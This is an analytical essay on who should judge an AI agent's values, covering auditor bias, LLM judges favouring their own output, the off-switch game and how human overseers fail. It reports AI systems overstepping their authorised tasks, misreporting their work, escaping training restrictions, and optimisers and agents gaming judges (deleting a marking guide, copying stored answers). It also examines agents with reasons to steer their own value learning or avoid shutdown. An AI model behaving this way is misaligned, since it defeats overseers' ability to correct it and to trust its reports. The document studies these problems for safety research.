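Motive is the first source of bias that people suspect. Research on financial auditors suggests that this bias mostly affects honest people, although people tend to imagine it as dishonesty. Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, and in the United States the company has traditionally chosen and paid its own auditors.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews the psychology behind a run of accounting scandals and proposes a theory called moral seduction. People who want to reach a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically, usually without realising. An auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year. The next year, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting that her first decision was doubtful,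 so she lets that pass too. By the fourth year, she and her client may be hiding what they have done, though she has felt independent throughout. In 2000 the chairman of an accountants' committee assured the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the company's role approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those in the investor's role 21%. If the role made no difference, a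 gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The first group also put more favourable values on the companies' finances, though the researchers did not count that difference as statistically significant.

An effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the manipulation was weak. Nobody's income depended on the answers, and participants were told in the consent form that the study was about auditor independence and bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, so they had unusual reason to be careful.

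A further experiment with 112 members of the public tested whether people believed their own biased judgements. Some played agents advising the buyer or seller of a company, and gave a public valuation. They then gave a private valuation to the experimenter, who offered extra money if it came close to the opinion of impartial experts. Moore and colleagues report that the bias carried over into the private valuations. If the agents had only been exaggerating for their clients, they should have stopped once they could earn more by being accurate.

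The evidence on whether large consulting fees bias real audits is mixed, and the accounting researcher Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Bazerman, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, had earlier urged the Commission to eliminate auditors' conflicts of interest rather than pursue better training and stronger sanctions.

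The designer of an AI agent probably has a stronger motive to judge favourably than these auditors had. They were judging accounts that somebody else had drawn up for an imaginary client, whereas she is judging her own work, and her income and reputation may depend on it. She also has reasons to find faults before her customers do, just as auditors have reasons to fear lawsuits. But those risks are distant and may never materialise, while delaying a launch costs money immediately.

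### Designers who reject their own work

Designers do sometimes condemn what they have made, so all of this may seem too pessimistic. In September 2026, after running its own tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and calls the decision rare for a major developer.

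OpenAI gave up a commercial launch on the judgement of its own safety staff, which counts against any claim that a designer's motive always prevails. By contrast, Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled the firm's internal professional standards group on Enron, as Moore and colleagues recount in their review of auditing. But OpenAI's incentives were unusual at the time. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, another of its models had got into an Australian health database, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development. Releasing a model with known faults would have been riskier than usual.

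The case shows much less about the shared standard. OpenAI wanted a model that stays within its authority and gives an honest account of its work, and it found that this one did neither reliably. Those are flaws in execution, as was the incident of 20 September, when a different OpenAI model got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes. A designer can be excellent at finding such flaws and still have no way of noticing that she wanted the wrong thing.

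Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that did not act without permission. When two aims conflict like this, a designer may question an intention that she would otherwise have left alone, and wonder whether she asked for too much persistence. The hospital's designer might also question her intention if she cared about equal treatment as well and noticed how often disabled patients went without a bed.

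Even then, the designer would settle the conflict by her own values. Users, other companies and the public may disagree about how much unauthorised action to tolerate in exchange for a more capable assistant, but OpenAI set the limit. It had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, although Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found that model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A company that judges each model mainly by comparison with the last one will catch a decline but miss any fault that both models have.

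A clearer counterexample would be a designer who withdrew an agent that did exactly what she had asked, because she had come to think she was wrong to ask for it. People do change their minds in this way, often because somebody with different values has complained.

### Every judge has values

If the designer's values disqualify her, it seems an outsider's values should disqualify him too. An ethics committee that calls the ranking unjust is also applying a standard, and it will have trouble seeing that standard's flaws. Buyl and colleagues regard neutrality as something each culture defines for itself, and decline to say which of their 19 models were biased. They draw on philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Chantal Mouffe, who doubt that anyone can judge from a neutral position. On this view, replacing the designer with an outsider only introduces a different bias.

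No judge is neutral, as the objection says, but an outsider can still be useful. To notice the designer's mistake, he needs values that differ from hers where hers are wrong. A second health economist who took the same course as the designer will add little, however independent he is in other respects. A representative of disabled patients may see the problem quickly. The representative may have blind spots about other patients, such as children, which the designer could point out.

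Someone whose values differ from the designer's will not necessarily raise useful objections. A person who thinks hospital beds should go to the highest bidder would object to nearly every decision the agent makes, and most of his objections would waste people's time. The representative's objection is worth hearing because she can support it with reasons and facts that people who don't share her values can examine. She can describe how the patients fared, or show that the rule would never put some of them first. Such support matters most when somebody has to rule on the complaint. A person can notice a problem for poor reasons and still be right to raise it, but a ruling needs better support than the judge's disagreement with the designer.

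Dale and Saad apply a similar idea to AI systems. They propose a "parliament" of systems with deliberately different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, the members are three copies of the language model GPT-4. One judges actions by their effect on total welfare, one by moral duties and one by common sense. The experimenters would show them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad arose for reasons unconnected with moral truth, then ask them to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The members would not know that the person was fictional. If the vote has to be unanimous, a single refusal prevents the killing. Dale and Saad think it reasonable to conjecture that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead the others, but they do not report having run the test.

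They also acknowledge that the proposal suits cases where doing nothing for a while is safe. In the hospital, waiting is often unsafe. If the judges can't agree on who should have the last bed, leaving it empty is worse than giving it to either patient, so somebody must have the power to decide while the argument continues.

A varied committee also cannot correct an error that all its members share. If evolution has given nearly everyone some mistaken value, a panel of doctors, patients and philosophers from six continents will probably have it too. The hospital's ranking is easier to deal with, because many people already object to it and can say why.

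## Can an agent be trusted to judge itself?

The hospital agent could re-examine all 1,000 of a month's decisions overnight at almost no cost, and it has no contract to lose. But if the designer's check is circular because she judges the agent by the values she built into it, the agent's own check seems no less circular, since it has no other values. How much this matters depends on whether the agent uses its own goal as the standard, treats its own verdicts as suspect, or passes them to a separate component for checking.

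### Judging a goal by that goal

Suppose the agent, which maximises years of life, asks whether it should instead give disabled patients an equal chance of a bed. It compares the two goals by years of life, as it would when deciding whether to resist a change, so it favours its present goal. An agent built to give equal chances would judge them by its own standard and reach the opposite conclusion. Almost any goal ranks first by its own standard, so ranking first is very weak evidence that the goal is a good one.

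A goal can fail by its own standard if pursuing it backfires. If disabled people heard about the ranking and stayed away from the hospital until they were desperately ill, the agent might save more years of life by dropping the rule. But it would be dropping the rule because it wastes years of life, not because it is unjust, which is the critics' complaint.

Letting the agent learn better values from people may not avoid this problem. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) found that such an agent's present values can interfere with the learning. In his main example, "Cake or Death", an agent considers it equally likely that the right thing to do is bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is correct.

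If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because an even chance of 3 points beats an even chance of 1, and that plan scores 1.5 on average. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, or to hear "death" and kill three people. By its present, undecided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking scores an average of 1. That is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

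The agent wrongly scores its future actions by the values it has today. If it used the values it would have learned by then, asking would score 2 (the average of 1 and 3) and it would ask. Armstrong shows that this fix isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier conversations that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then score only 1, because the agent would certainly end up baking one cake. Not asking would still score 1.5, so the agent does better by staying ignorant. If cakes were the easier option, it would be keen to ask, and would give up other things it values to get somebody to say "cake".

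Armstrong's remedy is that an agent which can predict what it will come to value should value it already. For every candidate set of values *u*, every action *a* and every fact *h*, he requires that

E[P(*u* is correct | *h*, *a*)] = P(*u* is correct | *h*).

Under this condition, no action the agent takes can shift its values, on average, in a direction it could have predicted. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The condition needs the fact *h* to cover a subtler case. Suppose the agent will find out which option is easier before it acts, and expects the answer to its question to be "whichever is harder". Cake and death are still equally likely to be right overall, yet the agent scores 1 if it hears the answer and 1.5 if it doesn't. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful.

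An agent that fails the condition can steer what it learns without lying. Armstrong suggests that it might choose whom to ask, question them when they are tired, or lead them with carefully chosen hypothetical cases. The hospital agent could ask a health economist whether beds should go where they do the most good, and never ask a disabled patient. It could then truthfully report that the people it consulted approved.

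Armstrong found a way to make an agent accept new values. When a legitimate signal tells it to switch from goal *u* to goal *v*, its score changes to *v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*), where E(*v*) is what it expects to achieve after switching and E(*u*) is what it would have expected had the signal failed. The two added terms cancel any expected gain or loss from switching, so the agent has no reason to block the switch or to bring it about. This is a version of the correcting term whose weaknesses Soares and colleagues described. Hudson's later method also aims to make nearly any goal open to change. Either method can make an agent easier to correct, but whoever sends the signal, not the agent, decides whether the new goal is an improvement.

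### An agent that expects to be wrong

Perhaps an agent could judge itself better if its designers built it to doubt itself. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idea. The agent would reason about itself "as if from the programmers' external perspective", as something unfinished that may contain mistakes. If it calculated that some drastic action would be wonderful, it would treat that result as a possible symptom of a fault and check with the programmers before acting. It would also doubt its prediction of their answer.

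Giving the agent several possible goals and a probability for each does not make it accept correction. Armstrong's agent had this kind of uncertainty, and it simply added up the scores from each goal and acted on the total. The designers might instead tell the agent that the right goal depends on what the programmers want. Arbital warns that a sufficiently advanced agent could then take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update its goal, and carry on without them. The agent is uncertain about what the programmers want, but not about the formula that turns facts about them into a goal. If that formula is wrong, the agent has no reason to let anyone correct it.

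Arbital describes a hope that this kind of humility has a simple core, one that would be the same even if aliens were building the agent. *0. CAST* also describes corrigibility as "a single, intuitive property", and its author, Max Harms, sees some chance that ordinary training could produce an agent that becomes more corrigible over time. There is little evidence either way. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. Testing would be difficult, because an agent that deferred to people while it was less capable than they are might reason differently later. Arbital proposes trained humility only as a second line of defence, alongside specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

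A more modest kind of self-doubt relies on statistics. An agent could take an "outside view" of its own reasoning by checking how often it has been wrong when it was equally confident. Suppose the hospital agent is 99% confident that two admission forms belong to one patient and is about to delete one of them. If it was wrong in 30 of the last 100 cases where it was this confident, it should ask a clerk, even if it can find nothing wrong with its reasoning this time.

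The agent can build part of that record itself by logging errors that events reveal, such as when a patient arrives to find that her form is gone, or when someone it expected to live ten years dies within one. But no later event will show the agent that its ranking of disabled patients is unjust. It will count no errors in these cases, so an outside view would make it more confident.

The agent could also try to produce a record by simulation. It could invent thousands of employers whose wishes it knows, simulate working for each of them, and count how often it misunderstands what they want. If most of the simulated agents that decide to disable their off switch are wrong to do so, the real agent has a reason to leave its own switch working. However, somebody has to choose the invented employers, and if they are all hospitals that care only about health gains, none of them will object to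 the ranking. The agent also has to decide which simulated cases resemble its present situation, using the same reasoning it is trying to test. To expose a flaw in the agent's values, the record needs to include the verdicts of somebody with different values.

### Using a second model as the judge

Another approach is to split the system in two. A solver works out which patient to admit, and a controller checks each proposal and can block it before it is carried out. The designer then doesn't have to make the solver accept correction, because the controller can stop it. But the controller also needs a standard to judge by, and if the designer gives it the same rule about years of life, it will miss the same mistakes as the solver.

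No simple rule can check whether a summary is accurate or an answer is helpful, so developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to judge these things, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Sometimes the judge is the model that produced the work, so researchers can measure whether it rates its own work too generously.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, without being told who had written them, and tended to choose its own. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own text, their preference for that text rose and fell with their ability to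 recognise it. But reversing the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

A model that prefers its own work may be right, because that work may be better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, but they had some indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. Those figures are invented, but the real ones also added up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own summaries. At least one model was wrong in each of those cases, but the figures don't show which.

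Later researchers tried to separate a model's bias towards its own answers from the merit of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold judgment" that stands in for the answer's true quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that such comparisons can still make confusion look like bias. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising a right answer to it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer fairly often, even without favouring itself.

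To allow for this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. On one set of open-ended tasks, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models'. Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than other models'. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to choose its own bad answers than other models'. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

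*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that the judges' apparent preference for their own work disappeared under closer analysis. Part of it came from two of the ten judges, which gave inflated marks and barely distinguished good work from bad. The rest reflected real differences in quality. For example, Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour its own work most, but nearly every other judge also rated that work among the best.

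However, the bias persists in some settings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with those of a panel of outside judges, and found that models still favoured their own answers. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. This suggests that models favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they know they wrote it, and that hiding the names won't help much. Together, these studies suggest that self-preference is real but smaller than the early work implied, and that it varies widely between models and tasks.

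### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having a different model do the judging may not solve the problem if the two models are too similar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family, including one study that adjusted for the quality of the answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among models from different families that make similar mistakes.

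To measure similarity, they had to allow for the fact that good models agree often simply because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. A standard measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

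If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

They then had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because strong models, which deserve higher marks, tend to resemble strong judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen had scored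 41% and the Llama model 51%.

These judges are now well out of date, and the effect of similarity was greatest among the small ones. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks. But it could do so without any favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a panel of leading models from several companies may be less independent than it looks, so its agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is right.

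### When the judge has the last word

A biased judge does more damage when a system changes itself based on the judge's verdicts. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such systems, mostly to review legal and commercial documents. One language model does a task and another scores the result. An optimiser, also a language model, rewrites the instructions and keeps whichever version scores best.

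In an early trial, the judge rated software out of five, and the optimiser tried to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The optimiser replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide, which a person later noticed during an audit.

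Another failure began when a faulty data import labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly objected to the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as an error because the objection contradicted the label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score went up.

Some agents could also read files on the computer, where they found the answers from earlier runs and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. They were caught because one question was written incorrectly and its official answer was to object to a full stop, which no honest agent would have done. Wahi now plants impossible questions so that a perfect score flags possible cheating.

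Improving the judge's instructions did not help much. Its ratings of software exactly matched the reference scores 46.3% of the time at first, and 42.6% after four rounds of tightening the marking guide. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the figure to 51.9%. Some of its errors came from poor judgement rather than inattention. For example, it noticed that one program discarded its own error messages, but praised this as defensive.

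In Wahi's solution, one model proposes a change and another reviews it, but neither can apply it. A coordinating agent applies the change only if it also passes fixed mechanical checks, which the reviewer can't overrule, and reverses it if results get worse. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed both the mechanical checks and the review but made results worse, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing the changes on cases with known answers exposed these failures.

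This is one engineer's account of systems that outsiders can't inspect. The systems all used models from a single family, and some of the test sets were tiny. People scored only 15 of the 54 software projects, and a model calibrated against those scores rated the rest. Wahi admits that the paper argues against this very arrangement, but says the alternative was no benchmark at all.

### What self-checks are good for

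Even so, Wahi argues for keeping AI judges as advisers, because nothing else can assess the meaning of so much text. In one run, the models used about 15,000 tokens (small pieces of text) to diagnose a problem, propose a change and review it. Testing the result on 100 cases took about 45 million tokens. Review uses so few tokens by comparison that it is worth doing every time, even if it catches only some of the bad changes.

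Self-checks can also cover far more cases than people can. Suppose an ethics committee has time to read 50 of the hospital agent's 1,000 decisions, chosen at random. On average, it will see one of the 20 misread ages and three of the 60 decisions in which a disabled patient lost a bed. The agent can compare every age with a date of birth and find nearly all of the 20, but this check will flag none of the 60. It catches misread ages because the date of birth is a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's first reading of the age, though it will fail if a clerk typed the date wrongly.

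The agent can still help with those 60 if somebody else supplies the standard. Once the committee has noticed three of them and suspects a pattern, it can ask for every case in which a patient didn't get a bed because of a disability that shortens life. The agent can list these decisions without regarding them as faulty. But it may have a reason not to list them honestly, because a full list could lead the committee to change its goal. The committee can check that the three cases it found are on the list, but three is a small sample, so it should go on reading some of the records itself.

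## When is an outside judge better than the designer?

An ethics committee that reads the hospital agent's records will sometimes misjudge a decision, and so will the designer. Which of them is the better judge depends on how often each is wrong, how much harm their mistakes do, and whether they make the same mistakes. We can work this out numerically with a simple model called the off-switch game, although it was invented to answer a different question.

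### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human, and *U* may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know what *U* is. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch first, which yields *U*.
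- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait, so that she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

If the robot doesn't ask, it should act when E[*U*], the average value of the action given the robot's information, is positive, and switch itself off otherwise. It can then expect max(E[*U*], 0). If it asks a human who never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so the robot can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), and it is more whenever the robot's information leaves open that *U* could be either positive or negative.

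The human's verdict is useful because the robot can learn something about *U* from it. Lightning could also shut the robot down, but it strikes during good plans as often as bad ones, so the robot gains nothing by staying exposed to it. A robot that already knows *U* has nothing to learn from asking, and if the human might choose wrongly, it does better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible.

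Most judges are somewhere between faultless and a toddler. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, the robot's gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

Here π′ is how fast π rises as *U* rises. The gain is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's decisions follow *U* closely. It is smaller when the robot strongly favors or opposes the action and the human is likely to overrule it.

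A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is worse at choosing which plan to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from, so designers shouldn't simply make their agents as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a version of the game where the designer builds the robot for a customer she has never met, using only market research about customers in general. The customer holds the switch, so the customer is the judge rather than the designer.

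To compare judges, we need to change what *U* means in the game. Until now it has meant what the action is worth to the person holding the switch, so a judge is faultless if she acts on her own preferences. The hospital's designer could then be faultless while approving every decision that puts disabled patients last. From here on, *U* will mean what an action is really worth, whoever is judging it. This assumes that the dispute between the ranking's critics and defenders has a right answer.

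### Comparing two judges

Suppose 60 of every 100 actions the agent proposes are good and worth +10 each, and the other 40 are bad and worth −10 each. These figures are invented, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't make this comparison. If the agent acts on every proposal without asking, it gains 600 and loses 400, an average of 2 per proposal. A faultless judge would approve only the good actions, which would raise the average to 6.

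The designer approves all the good actions, but she has a blind spot and blocks only a quarter of the bad ones. The outsider has no blind spot but is careless, so he misjudges each proposal with probability *p*. The last column of the table shows the results when *p* is one in five.

| Who must approve | Good actions approved, of 60 | Bad actions approved, of 40 | Average value | Value if *p* = 0.2 |
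|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| A faultless judge | 60 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The designer | 60 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| The outsider | 60(1 − *p*) | 40*p* | 6 − 10*p* | 4 |
| Both, if their mistakes are unrelated | 60(1 − *p*) | 30*p* | 6 − 9*p* | 4.2 |
| Both, if he shares her blind spot and also blocks good actions with probability *p* | 60(1 − *p*) | 30 | 3 − 6*p* | 1.8 |

The outsider judges better than the designer if his error rate, *p*, is below 0.3. The designer is wrong about 30 of every 100 proposals, and all mistakes are equally bad here, so the better judge is the one who makes fewer. The outsider doesn't need to understand the agent as well as she does. At *p* = 0.2, for every 100 proposals, he blocks 12 good actions that she would have approved but stops 22 more bad ones than she does.

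Requiring both to approve is better than relying on the designer alone if *p* is below 1/3. It is also slightly better than relying on the outsider alone, because the designer catches a quarter of the bad actions he misses. Most of the benefit comes from the outsider. At *p* = 0.2, requiring both raises the average by 1.2 compared with the designer alone, but by only 0.2 compared with the outsider alone.

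If the outsider shares the designer's blind spot, also requiring his approval makes things worse. He approves the same 30 bad actions she does and occasionally refuses a good one. Once *p* is above 1/6, the two together do worse than an agent that asks nobody. A committee of health economists who took the designer's course might share her blind spot. So might a panel of AI models, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

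An outside judge is most valuable where mistakes do great harm. If each bad action were worth −50 instead of −10, the designer's approval would be worth −9 on average, and switching the agent off would be better than letting it run with her as its only judge. The outsider would be worth 6 − 26*p*, or 0.8 at *p* = 0.2, and the two together would be worth 1.8. If instead each good action were worth 50 and each bad one still −10, needless refusals would be the greater danger. The outsider would then have to be wrong less than about 9% of the time to do better than the designer.

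In practice nobody has these figures, because counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing which actions were really bad, and the judges may disagree about that. The designer would put her own error rate at zero. If a faultless outsider blocked the 30 bad actions that she approves, she would say he was wrong 30% of the time. Execution flaws can often be checked against a fact, such as a date of birth, so the hospital could test how carefully each judge reads the records. That test would not show whether a judge's values are sound.

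### Why overseers make mistakes

The outsider's *p* depends partly on what he can see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a made-up reference in a scientific paper. It can look exactly like a real one, so someone who reads only the paper can't tell whether the cited work exists. Ten more such readers wouldn't help, but one who searched the literature could find out. Li, Liu and colleagues also describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. It came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

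A hospital committee has the same problem if it sees only the agent's own summary of each case. If the summary wrongly gives a woman's age as 83, every member will have the wrong age. A phone call to the ward might reveal the error, but adding members to the committee won't.

An overseer also has little time to act, especially when an agent works through a long series of steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were, Li and colleagues calculate that the chance of getting 13 steps in a row right is about 51%, and that it drops below half with a fourteenth. An overseer who wants at least even odds that nothing has gone wrong must therefore check every 13 steps, or eight times in a 100-step task. The overseer should also check before any irreversible step.

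Frequent checks don't help much if they are careless. Li and colleagues' formula limits the chance of a fault surviving any of the eight checks to 3.8% when each check corrects 99% of the faults that reach it. That limit rises to about 56% when each check corrects 80%.

Overseers already have a lot to read. Google reports that AI now generates 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users develop "approval fatigue" when agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

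Overseers also tend to lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who supervise AI agents. A hospital's bed managers may judge the agent very well in its first year but much worse by its fifth, and managers who arrive after the agent may never learn to allocate beds themselves.

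People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers documented it in aviation and other settings long before language models existed, and attribute it to a mix of technical, psychological and social causes. A warning to the overseer may therefore not remove it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. But the bias arises in the organisation using the system, which decides how many cases each person must review and how quickly. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the rule would be easy to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on the machine requires showing what an unbiased person would have decided.

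Automation bias affects the comparison differently from carelessness, because an outsider who approves a proposal without looking at it never blocks a good action. If he did this with a fraction *d* of the proposals and judged the rest perfectly, he would be worth 6 − 4*d*, which is more than the designer as long as *d* is below three-quarters. The greater danger may be that the designer checks less carefully because she thinks he is checking too.

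Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who review an agent's work, training them to recognise fatigue, and having the agent's software interrupt them at important moments so that they stop and think. They also cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. The hospital could therefore have the committee choose a patient before seeing the agent's choice.

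None of this research gives a realistic value for *p*. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and draw on other people's studies, many of which did not involve AI agents. Most of these pressures also affect the designer. If she reviews 1,000 decisions a month, she will get tired too, and she may trust the agent even more because she built it.

### Whether the agent will listen

A good judge is useful only if the agent asks him and follows his answer. In the off-switch game, the agent asks only because it expects to do better by asking. With the original figures, it would ask the careless outsider if 6 − 10*p* were more than 2, so he would have to be wrong less than 40% of the time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve her better. According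 to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether this disobedience is "a feature" or "a bug".

This is desirable if the agent is right about what the human wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the agent is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns what a person values from what she does.) In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the human has one set of preferences and −50 if she has another, and the two are equally likely. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent, so that it reads the −50 as +54.

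In 5% of cases, the human has the second set of preferences and the agent has the error. It then takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She loses 2.5 on average from these cases, more than she can gain from all the others together, so she would be better off without the agent. A shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty agent assigns a higher value to carrying on than to stopping, whichever preferences she has. A wiser human would be no better off, because the error is in the agent's model of her.

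Carey instead proposes programming the agent to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it believes. The human can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The human gets a payoff of 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This fails if the agent finds a way to reach its goal while avoiding every situation in which the shutdown button works. But Carey argues it is safer to depend on one small, verified piece of code than on everything the agent believes about human values.

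An agent with no such error may still avoid asking if it knows something that the judge doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the hospital agent detects that a ward is about to lose power and wants to move a patient out. If the committee can see only that the patient is comfortable, it will probably refuse, so the agent serves her better by not asking. More information never reduces what the agent and the judge can achieve together, but adding a limited channel of communication can make the agent defer less often. Outsiders usually know less than the designer about what the agent is doing, so this is a reason either to prefer the designer or to give outsiders more access.

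A judge who knows things the agent doesn't can also cause trouble. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the human has observed. A disabled patient's daughter knows things about her mother's care that no one entered in the hospital's records. That knowledge is much of what makes her useful as a judge, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that lacks it.

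### Agents that have finished learning

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may not learn people's actual preferences. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* warns that an agent that learns eagerly has no further reason to defer to people once it has learnt all it can about what they want. It adds that an agent that can foresee this also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can later work out what people want and pursue it itself.

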